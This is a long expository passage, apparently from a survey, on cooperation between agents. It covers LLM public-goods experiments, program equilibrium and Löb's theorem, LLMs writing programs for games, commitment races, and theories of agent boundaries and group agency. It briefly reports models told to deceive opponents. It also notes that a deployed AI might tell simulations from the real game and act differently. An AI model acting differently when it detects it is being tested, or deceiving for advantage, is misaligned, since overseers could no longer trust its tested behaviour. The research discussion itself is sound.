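In the first experiment, seeing the opponent's name made selfish players more generous and public-spirited players less generous. The second experiment used different wording, did not ask for reasoning, and did not repeat the rules and the opponent's name every round. Most of the effect disappeared, and some of it reversed. The repetition may have contributed to the effect in the first experiment, since one of Claude Sonnet 4's responses included a complaint about "the SEVENTH reminder".

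The third experiment used groups of four real copies of the same model. Models showed no general tendency to favour their copies. Under instructions to pursue the collective good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round when told it was playing itself, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. Qwen3 also gave up to 2.5 points more when instructed to be selfish, but Llama 4 gave less under that instruction. GPT-4o showed no significant change.

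The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can know its opponent's name without knowing how that opponent will choose. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which found that cooperation depends on whether a model expects the other player to reason as it does, not on whether the two are the same model. With a similarity score, a model is given that expectation directly. A model that learns only that its opponent is "GPT-4o" has to infer whether they reason alike, and Long and Teplica's models seldom mentioned this inference in their reasoning.

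## Cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies have to infer how alike they are, and a causal reasoner defects even against an exact copy. If each player instead submits a program that reads the other program's code before acting, a player's choice of program affects what the other program does, so even a causal reasoner can have good reason to submit one that cooperates.

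In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns an action, and the players get the rewards for those actions. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player gains by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz gave the standard definition in 2004. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard.

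### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, each player earns 3 when both submit this program. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the switcher earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The players can therefore cooperate without repeated rounds or reputations.

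The comparison also makes the program fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that versions of the program in C++ and Python would also defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of approved opponents, but it would cover only programs the programmer had thought of.

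A more robust program would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Plain simulation fails because two programs that simulate each other never finish. Researchers have found two solutions, one using proofs and the other using randomness.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express claims about programs once each program is assigned a number. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

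When FairBot meets another FairBot, each is waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate. It seems that neither search could ever succeed, so both should defect. In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "Peano arithmetic proves φ", and ⊢ φ when it does prove φ. Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } \vdash \varphi$$

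By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for those φ that it can prove anyway. For example, if Peano arithmetic could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, it could also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and by the theorem it could then prove 0 = 1. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Peano arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

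1. □A → B and □B → A. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, as its code shows.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of both claims yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

The last line uses Löb's theorem, which holds for the following reason. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate". Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then C". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Peano arithmetic can check that proof, so it also proves that Ψ is provable. Together with Ψ, this gives a proof of C, and by line 4 a proof of C makes C true. So if Ψ is provable, then C. This is what Ψ states, so the argument proves Ψ, and C follows. Because Ψ refers to itself, the argument doesn't need an endless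 chain of proofs about proofs.

Two FairBots would both defect if neither found a proof that the other cooperates, but Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, so they cooperate. The argument uses only what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, as do many that search for proofs in different formal systems.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns 3 when it could have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if an opponent passes two tests:

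- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Peano arithmetic, with an added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot passes only because of the added axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic cannot rule out such a proof without the added assumption that it is consistent. The table gives the reward to the program in each row.

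| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact-copy program | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact-copy program | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Barasz and colleagues use an example to answer the objection that taking advantage of CooperateBot is unkind. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to reciprocate. The example works because nobody cares about the virus. If a player does care about a trusting opponent, the payoffs should already include that concern, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

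No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. Barasz and colleagues' TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. Against TrollBot, CooperateBot earns 3 and PrudentBot earns 1.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot's search for a proof may never end. Critch solved this problem by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most k characters. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call the resulting program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot. If k is large enough, two DupocBots each find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. When the researchers described this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95 percent guessed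 that the search would fail.

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, because Löb's theorem supplies a short proof of defection. This happens even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot, in that it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations about to open their records to each other should first adopt DupocBot's rule and cooperate on evidence of cooperation. That may be good advice, but the theorem supports it only loosely because organisations rarely act on formal proofs.

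Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and CupodBot would cooperate, but they could not prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved it with an argument from symmetry:

1. They use a proof system with one symbol for "cooperate" and one for "defect". An axiom says that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
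2. Swapping the two actions in DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, turns it into CupodBot, and the reverse. By step 1, a search and its swapped version succeed or fail together, so swapping both programs in a match reverses both actions.
3. Suppose DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b. After the swap, CupodBot is in DupocBot's place and plays the opposite of a. But the match is still between the same two programs, so CupodBot also plays b. The programs must therefore play opposite actions.
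4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, and with the payoffs above, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. Critch and colleagues had considered a symmetry argument but saw that it could fail because the proof checker might not treat the two actions alike. Duclaux and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a symmetrical proof system, so their theorem applies to that system.

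They also formalized the whole theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and language-model agents wrote most of the code. To trust the results, a reader has to examine ten basic definitions.

The work corrected a mistake in the earlier paper by Critch and colleagues, which stated that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and for large k it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true, so a proof that DIMCID defects also proves this statement. A proof of defection would therefore cause DIMCID to defect, and Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. Machine-checked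 proofs are worth the effort because specialists can misjudge a match even between two programs of a few lines each.

The outcomes of some matches are still unknown, including one between two PrudentBots that search only proofs of up to k characters. Each must prove that the other would defect against DefectBot, which requires a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails. Nobody knows whether proofs that short exist. The two bots cooperate if such proofs exist and defect otherwise. Barasz and colleagues' original version avoids the problem by adding the consistency axiom, but with limited searches, the DefectBot test would need a larger k rather than stronger axioms.

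### Simulating the opponent

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, makes simulation work by adding randomness. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the resulting action.

If two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. But each run has a chance ε of cooperating without starting another simulation. With ε = 0.05, a chain lasts 20 runs on average, and only 0.6 percent of chains last more than 100. The last run in the chain cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both programs always cooperate.

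A program that always defects gains little. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with it 5 percent of the time, so the defector earns 1.2 on average instead of 1. More generally, suppose an opponent cooperates with probability q. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent's expected reward is

$$1 + 4\varepsilon + (3 - 5\varepsilon)\,q - (1-\varepsilon)\,q^2$$

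When ε is at most 1/3, the expected payoff from switching is highest at q = 1, where it equals 3. No switch is then profitable, so two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. His method also turns other repeated-game strategies into programs for a single round. Unlike the exact-copy program, these programs respond identically to any two opponents that act alike, even if their code differs.

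*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers what happens when players submit different kinds of cooperative program. An ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent, can cooperate with a proof-based FairBot, again by Löb's theorem. If there is a proof that the simulating program is certain to cooperate, the proof-based program cooperates. Every simulation of the proof-based program then returns "cooperate", so the simulating program is certain to cooperate. This implication, from the existence of the proof to certain cooperation, is the condition that Löb's theorem needs, so the proof exists.

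With more than two players, the simulations multiply. Suppose each of three programs cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. With ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process ends with probability ε/(1 − ε), or about 5 percent. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* describes programs that finish with more players, and also handles players with private information. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) also extends the approach to more players. According to a summary in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), Cooper et al. show that without a shared source of randomness, simulation cannot support every outcome that the exact-copy method can.

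### Partial knowledge of the other program

An agent often knows something about another agent's program without having the full code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which is a probability distribution over possible programs. The opponent's real program determines this belief, but several programs may produce the same belief. A program cooperates if it assigns a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with under full knowledge, where α measures the program's caution.

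For example, a DupocBot with α = 0.8 might assign probability 0.5 to its opponent being another DupocBot, 0.35 to CooperateBot and 0.15 to DefectBot. The first two add up to 0.85, which is above α, so it cooperates. If the opponent is actually DefectBot, DupocBot earns nothing, so it is no longer protected against exploitation.

Information about an opponent's program helps only if it reveals how the program will act. Suppose each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that program equilibria without randomisation then have exactly the same outcomes as the ordinary game's equilibria without randomisation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. Cooperation is not stable because a player could switch to a defecting program and the opponent would go on cooperating.

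They tested intermediate cases with a library of eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that simulate their opponents. Each program received 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Transparency t is the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes. The researchers calculated the equilibria for each t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at each of nine levels of caution. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average rewards became more common.

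At full transparency, the game had three groups of equilibria: full cooperation, full defection, and one in which both players cooperated with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player used DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation.

At lower transparency, cooperation appeared suddenly. With α = 0.8 and information about how programs behave, mutual defection was the only equilibrium at t = 0.47, but at t = 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every population reached it. With α = 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about the text of the code. With α = 1, cooperation required full transparency. Below the threshold, populations settled on defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

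The theorem about indistinguishable programs makes the general pattern believable, but the thresholds depend on the eight programs, the all-or-nothing rule for α, and the assumption that the short proofs of failed searches don't exist. If those proofs do exist, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold, and 95.9 percent of populations reach full cooperation at full transparency instead of all of them.

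### Language models in program games

Until recently, reading an unfamiliar program was too hard for most entrants in such games. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, and the top three programs ignored the code and played at random. Language models can read code, and researchers have used them to write and interpret the programs.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6 percent of the time on the original code, and 84.2 percent when random strings replaced all the names in it. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. Current models are far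 more capable, so these figures underestimate what models can do now.

In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players. At each of the ten stages in a match, each player saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a program to play ten rounds. The program could also read the opponent's current code. The researchers told some players only to maximise their reward, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and lose points when the other takes coins of their colour.

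All three types did best against the honest players, but the deceptive players did not earn much more than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, the plain reward-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest players was stable, and so was a population of deceptive players.

These results provide little evidence about program equilibrium. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they relied mainly on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and more like tit for tat, which sustains cooperation in repeated games even when players cannot see each other's code.

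Glass replaces code with plain language. In his game, a player called the dictator has 60 units and either splits them equally with a recipient or takes everything. The reward for x units is ln(1 + x), so sharing gives both players 3.43, while taking gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient nothing. Each player's strategy is a short document, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including itself. The table shows five of them.

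| Strategy | When it shares | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient cooperates, but not with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both reward cooperators and punish selfish players, yet they take everything from each other. Cooperation coalition punishes unconditionally generous players because they let selfish players prosper, while Chivalry punishes anyone who exploits the generous. In simulated populations with strong selection, about 80 percent of random starting points led to a mixture that included Cooperation coalition and almost no generous players. The other 20 percent led to a mixture in which Chivalry protected generous players.

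The judge must also decide what happens when two Mirrors meet, because the documents don't determine it. Both sharing and both taking are equally consistent with their rules, and Claude chose sharing. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, but here the outcome depends on the judge's own tendencies. Those tendencies seem to be widely shared, since GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude's decisions in 79 of 81 pairings and Claude Fable 5 in 78. The poor result for Selfish is less informative, because seven of the nine strategies were conditional and all seven took everything from it.

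### Many equilibria and commitment races

Cooperation is only one of many program equilibria. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot. Likewise, in Glass's game, no player gains by switching from Selfish if everyone else is Selfish. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" showing, roughly, that program equilibria can produce any combination of expected rewards that independent play allows, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure on its own.

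Some of these equilibria favour one player. Suppose Alice's program defects against Bob's a quarter of the time, while Bob's always cooperates with hers. Both programs always defect against any other program. Alice earns 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5 and Bob earns 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. Neither can gain by switching programs, because the other's program would then always defect and the player who switched would earn at most 1.

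Bob could have made the same demand first. Each player therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, a problem that AI safety researchers call a commitment race. If both commit to the greedy program, neither meets the other's condition, and both earn 1. Each player also has a reason to commit without working out the consequences, because the other may commit in the meantime. Bob could announce that he will reject unfair demands, but this deters Alice only if she learns of it before she commits.

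Tennenholtz's model has no such race because the players submit their programs simultaneously, but the players still have to coordinate on an equilibrium. FairBot and PrudentBot solve this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious fair outcome. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, the players face a bargaining problem that similar programs do not solve.

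### From short programs to neural networks

Researchers have so far studied the proof-based programs more than they have run them. The time needed to search every string of up to k characters grows exponentially with k. Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first, but programmers would have to know roughly what proof to expect. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the results of their matches by proving theorems about the programs, because running the searches would take too long.

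Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A simulating program avoids this problem because it only has to run the network, but it needs the network's weights, its instructions and everything else that affects the network's choice. The network must also behave the same way in a simulation as in the real game. This is guaranteed in a program game, because a program gets the same input in both cases. A deployed AI system might detect differences between the two, and tests on sample inputs don't rule out different behaviour on other inputs.

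More practically, AI systems could write short programs to act for them, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. Other agents could then read or simulate the programs without having to understand the networks that wrote them. Each side would still need assurance that the program it reads is the one that will run, and that the other system can't bypass it.

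## Where one agent ends and a group becomes an agent

In a program game, each player is a program that reads the other's source code and returns an action, so it is clear where each player ends. A cell or a company has no source code to define its boundary. An AI system that runs in many copies and uses other programs as tools involves several pieces of code, none of which defines where the system ends. In these cases, an observer has to decide which parts belong to the agent and whether several agents together count as one.

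### Markov blankets and leaky boundaries

A Markov blanket around part of a system is a set of variables that carries all the information the rest of the world provides about that part. Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s for networks of variables linked by probabilities. For example, suppose someone in a windowless room learns about the weather only from a phone. Once an observer knows everything the phone has shown, knowing the weather doesn't help them any further in working out what the person believes about it. The phone is then a Markov blanket around those beliefs.

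Active inference, the neuroscientific model in which goals are probability distributions over observations, uses blankets to mark off living systems. It divides each blanket into sensory states, through which the world affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the world. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, the AI safety researcher explains how such a system acts. A brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise it or change the world to fit it, so a person who predicts a cup of tea in their hand may reach for one. Evolution has fixed a few predictions, such as a normal body temperature, so that evidence cannot revise them and the animal has to act to fulfil them. It then learns other predictions that help fulfil these, such as wearing a coat on a cold day. Without the fixed predictions,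 the system would only try to make its surroundings predictable.

A Markov blanket alone can't identify an agent, because every variable in a network has one, made up of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The inside of a stone has a blanket too. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world and are named after Karl Friston, the founder of active inference. The mathematics supports only the first kind. Treating blankets as real boundaries requires extra assumptions about what exists, and the argument then rests mostly on those assumptions.

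Critch adds a requirement of this sort in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He divides the world at each time step t into the system's inside or "viscera" $V_t$, an active boundary $A_t$, a passive boundary $P_t$ and the environment $E_t$. A living system must also make decisions that keep this division going. Real boundaries leak, so he measures the leaks in both directions:

$$\text{Infiltration} = \mathrm{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

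$$\text{Exfiltration} = \mathrm{Agg}_t\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another, and Agg is an average or maximum over time. Suppose a toxin is outside a cell half the time, the cell's receptors can't detect it, and it gets in 10 percent of the time when it is there. Infiltration is then 0.05 bits per step. If the toxin always got in when it was there, infiltration would be 1 bit per step. A rule that predicts the cell's next state from its inside and boundary alone can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero.

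A boundary can leak without being violated. When two paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA, both boundaries leak temporarily, but each paramecium opens its membrane as a result of its own decision rule. Critch suspects that respect for boundaries in this sense is a natural norm for very different organisms to settle on, though he has not proved it.

Because the measure tracks correlation, it can miss a real breach of the boundary. If the cell's receptors always registered the toxin, we could already tell from $P_t$ whether the toxin was there, and measured infiltration would be zero even if the toxin poured straight through the membrane. If the world's whole history were certain, every division of it would count as having a perfect boundary. An experimenter could do better by adding the toxin while blocking the receptors and checking whether the inside changes, much as Kenton and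 colleagues tested for agency by changing the ice under a mouse. Moving agents are also difficult to handle, because if the variables describe fixed regions of space, no fixed set of them surrounds a grasshopper that may hop left or right.

### Agents as sets of options

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the outcome of each combination. A frame with finitely many options is a matrix, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. The same world can have many frames, each dividing agent from environment differently, and the division doesn't need to follow a physical surface.

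Suppose Alice and Bob are deciding whether to order pizza or cook. If they order and the pizzeria is closed, they cook after all. Treated as one agent, they have this frame:

| Alice and Bob | Pizzeria open | Pizzeria closed |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Pizza | Home cooking |
| Cook | Home cooking | Home cooking |

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines an agent as able to ensure something if at least one row contains only outcomes in which that thing is true. Alice and Bob can ensure a home-cooked meal by choosing the second row, but they can't ensure pizza.

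Now let Alice be the agent and move Bob into her environment. Suppose the two of them order if either votes for pizza.

| Alice | Open, Bob votes for pizza | Open, Bob votes to cook | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for pizza | Pizza | Pizza | Home cooking |
| Votes to cook | Pizza | Home cooking | Home cooking |

Both rows contain pizza, so Alice can't ensure a home-cooked meal. The two tables describe the same physical situation and differ only in where the line between agent and environment falls.

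Frames also define observation. An agent that sees the weather before deciding whether to carry an umbrella has four rows instead of two, because it can also choose to carry one only in rain or only in sun. No agent can both observe and control the same fact. If an agent could observe whether it was going to carry an umbrella, it could adopt the contradictory policy of carrying one exactly when it wasn't going to.

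An agent is a subagent of a larger agent if its choices help determine which option the larger agent takes. Formally, the smaller agent's frame can be built by combining the larger agent's frame with a second frame whose outcomes are the larger agent's options. Here the second frame has Alice's votes as rows, Bob's votes as columns, and "order" and "cook" as outcomes.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the same definition for an agent that has made a commitment. If Alice and Bob promise never to order, the agent with only the "cook" row is a subagent of the original pair. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent is a team member of the original agent, possibly after that agent has given up some options.

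Being a subagent differs from being a physical part, because two agents can each be a subagent of the other. In an example from *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide. She is a subagent of the pair she forms with Bob. But if she commits not to delegate, she has exactly the pair's options, cake and pie, so the pair is also a subagent of her.

### An ant colony at several levels

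Any collection of agents whose combined choices affect the world has a frame, even two strangers on different continents, so having a frame is not enough to make a group an agent. Kulveit uses Dennett's test, under which a group is an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it gives a short and useful description of what it does. By this test, a company is often an agent, while a crowd in a shopping centre usually isn't.

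An ant colony easily passes a behavioural test of agency, since its foragers reorganise when someone moves their food and find another trail when one is blocked. Researchers locate this agency at different levels. An economist can treat each ant as an agent that responds to scent trails as a trader responds to prices. A biologist can treat the colony as a single organism whose ants resemble cells. A cognitive scientist can describe the colony as a mind that stores memories in its trails and directs attention by sending out workers.

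These descriptions can coexist, but they aren't interchangeable. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares models of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest path through a maze. A control theorist's feedback model predicts that it will not improve from one trial to the next, while a developmental biologist's model of cooperating regions better captures its responses to new obstacles. So experiments can show which level of description works better for a given purpose. For an ant, "follow the strongest trail" may predict behaviour so well that adding beliefs and goals helps little. The colony would then be an agent made up of ants that barely count as agents themselves.

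A reader's review of Kulveit's essay *Hierarchical Agency* proposes a formal test: a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes it better than every alternative. Suppose two players can each show heads, show tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each player's toss may show intent, since tossing is best for a player who wants to match and expects the other to foresee and avoid any fixed choice. The pair shows no collective intent, because its expected utility is an average over four outcomes, and choosing the best of those outcomes directly would be at least as good. If one player shows heads and the other tails, the pair shows collective intent, because a utility function could reward exactly that result. The test is too permissive as it stands, since two strangers who happen to show heads and tails would pass.

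### Kulveit's missing theory

Kulveit thinks AI safety lacks a mathematical theory of hierarchical agency, meaning agents made of other agents. He asks three things of it:

- Agents at every level are the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which people vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
- It can describe real situations, including conflict between levels and a whole that gains agency at its members' expense.
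- It represents beliefs and goals.

Cartesian frames meet the first requirement but not the third. They list what a company and its employees can do, but cannot express that the company wants its employees to be more loyal.

Kulveit's hardest case is a cult whose members approve of what they do and share the cult's goals. Comparing utility functions reveals no conflict, yet the members seem to have lost some of their own agency to the group. Kulveit also worries about companies and states that gradually move their thinking from people to AI systems. These institutions treat people well partly because they depend on them, and that reason would weaken as AI systems took over.

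### Harsanyi's theorem and agents as coalitions

Economists have had a theory of groups with goals since 1955, when John Harsanyi proved his aggregation theorem. It has three premises:

- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every member weakly prefers one lottery to another, so does the group.

The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, apart from its choice of zero:

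$$U_{\text{group}} = \sum_i w_i U_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

The third premise makes the group's valuation depend only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing lotteries averages their expected utilities, so the dependence has to be linear. This meets Kulveit's first requirement, since the members and the group are all expected-utility maximisers.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thinks the result is too rigid. Suppose Alice and Bob want only cake, and each extra slice is worth as much to them as the last. With unequal weights, the group gives all the cake to one of them. With equal weights, it doesn't care who gets it. It can't prefer a coin toss to both certain outcomes, although the toss seems fairer. That preference would violate independence, as did preferring a coin toss to either bet in Ellsberg's urn.

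Much of the trouble comes from assuming that every slice of the cake is worth the same. If a share x of the cake is instead worth √x, equal weights give an even split. Even when every slice is worth the same, both agents can prefer a rule that gives everything to one of them, if they choose it before knowing who will benefit. Suppose their budget will buy ten slices for one agent or six for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply. Splitting the money equally gives each an expected four slices, while spending it all on the agent who is cheaper to supply gives each an expected five.

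Ngo's better objection is that the deal may not last. A party that turns out to be hard to satisfy has a reason to leave, and both parties have reasons to lie about this beforehand. He therefore proposes modelling agents as coalitions held together by procedures that members do best to follow honestly, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses. He suggests that within a single mind, prediction markets could settle beliefs, auctions could select plans and votes could settle values. He conjectures that bargaining utility maximisers would often arrive at something like this, but has no proof.

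Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If Alice is confident of sun and Bob of rain, both will welcome a deal that puts her in charge if it is sunny and him in charge if it rains. No fixed pair of weights describes that deal. Critch found that efficient deals of this kind shift influence towards whoever predicted better, which gives some support to Ngo's markets.

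### When every member gains

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, develop a more exact version. As in active inference, an agent is a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, and it values an outcome o at $\log P_i(o)$. A group multiplies its members' probabilities, with weights $\beta_i$ that sum to 1, and rescales by Z:

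$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Taking logarithms turns this product into Harsanyi's weighted sum. A member gains by joining if its expected value is higher under P than under its own distribution.

Suppose Alice and Bob both lean strongly towards cooking, but differ over the alternatives.

| Distribution | Cooking | Pizza | Curry | Expected value for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
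| Alice alone | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.358 |
| Bob alone | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.533 |
| Product, equal weights | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | −0.318 |
| Simple average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.445 |

The product raises Alice's expected value, and by symmetry Bob's, because it puts more weight on the outcome they both favour. The simple average lowers it for both. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. With only two outcomes, the product can't either, because the group's probability lies between the members'. The member who favours an outcome more strongly is then worse off if both favour the same one, and both are worse off if they favour different ones.

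The gain in the table is less impressive than it looks because Alice's baseline is to pick a meal at random from her own distribution. If she always cooked, her expected value would be −0.105, which is better than the group offers. The formula alone also can't be used to identify subagents inside a neural network. For any output distribution $P$ and any positive $P_1$, there is a $P_2$ proportional to $P^2/P_1$ that combines with $P_1$ to give $P$, so every network has infinitely many possible pairs of "members". Requiring both members to gain excludes some pairs, but it doesn't show that the rest correspond to anything in the network.

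### Three friends and an inconsistent majority

Groups also need beliefs, and combining their members' beliefs can fail even when each member's beliefs are consistent. Carol joins Alice and Bob. All three agree that they should order pizza if and only if the pizzeria is open and they can afford it.

| | Is it open? | Can they afford it? | Should they order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
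| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions but rejects what follows from them. Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no procedure, majority voting or any other, can always give complete and consistent group judgements on linked questions like these if it accepts any consistent views from members, counts members equally, and settles every question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone.

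A group can avoid inconsistent judgements by voting only on the two conditions and drawing the conclusion from the results. The friends then order pizza, although two of the three think they shouldn't. List and Pettit infer that a group which keeps its judgements consistent must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. This is a good reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right, since knowing the members' views on a question isn't enough to know the group's view on it.

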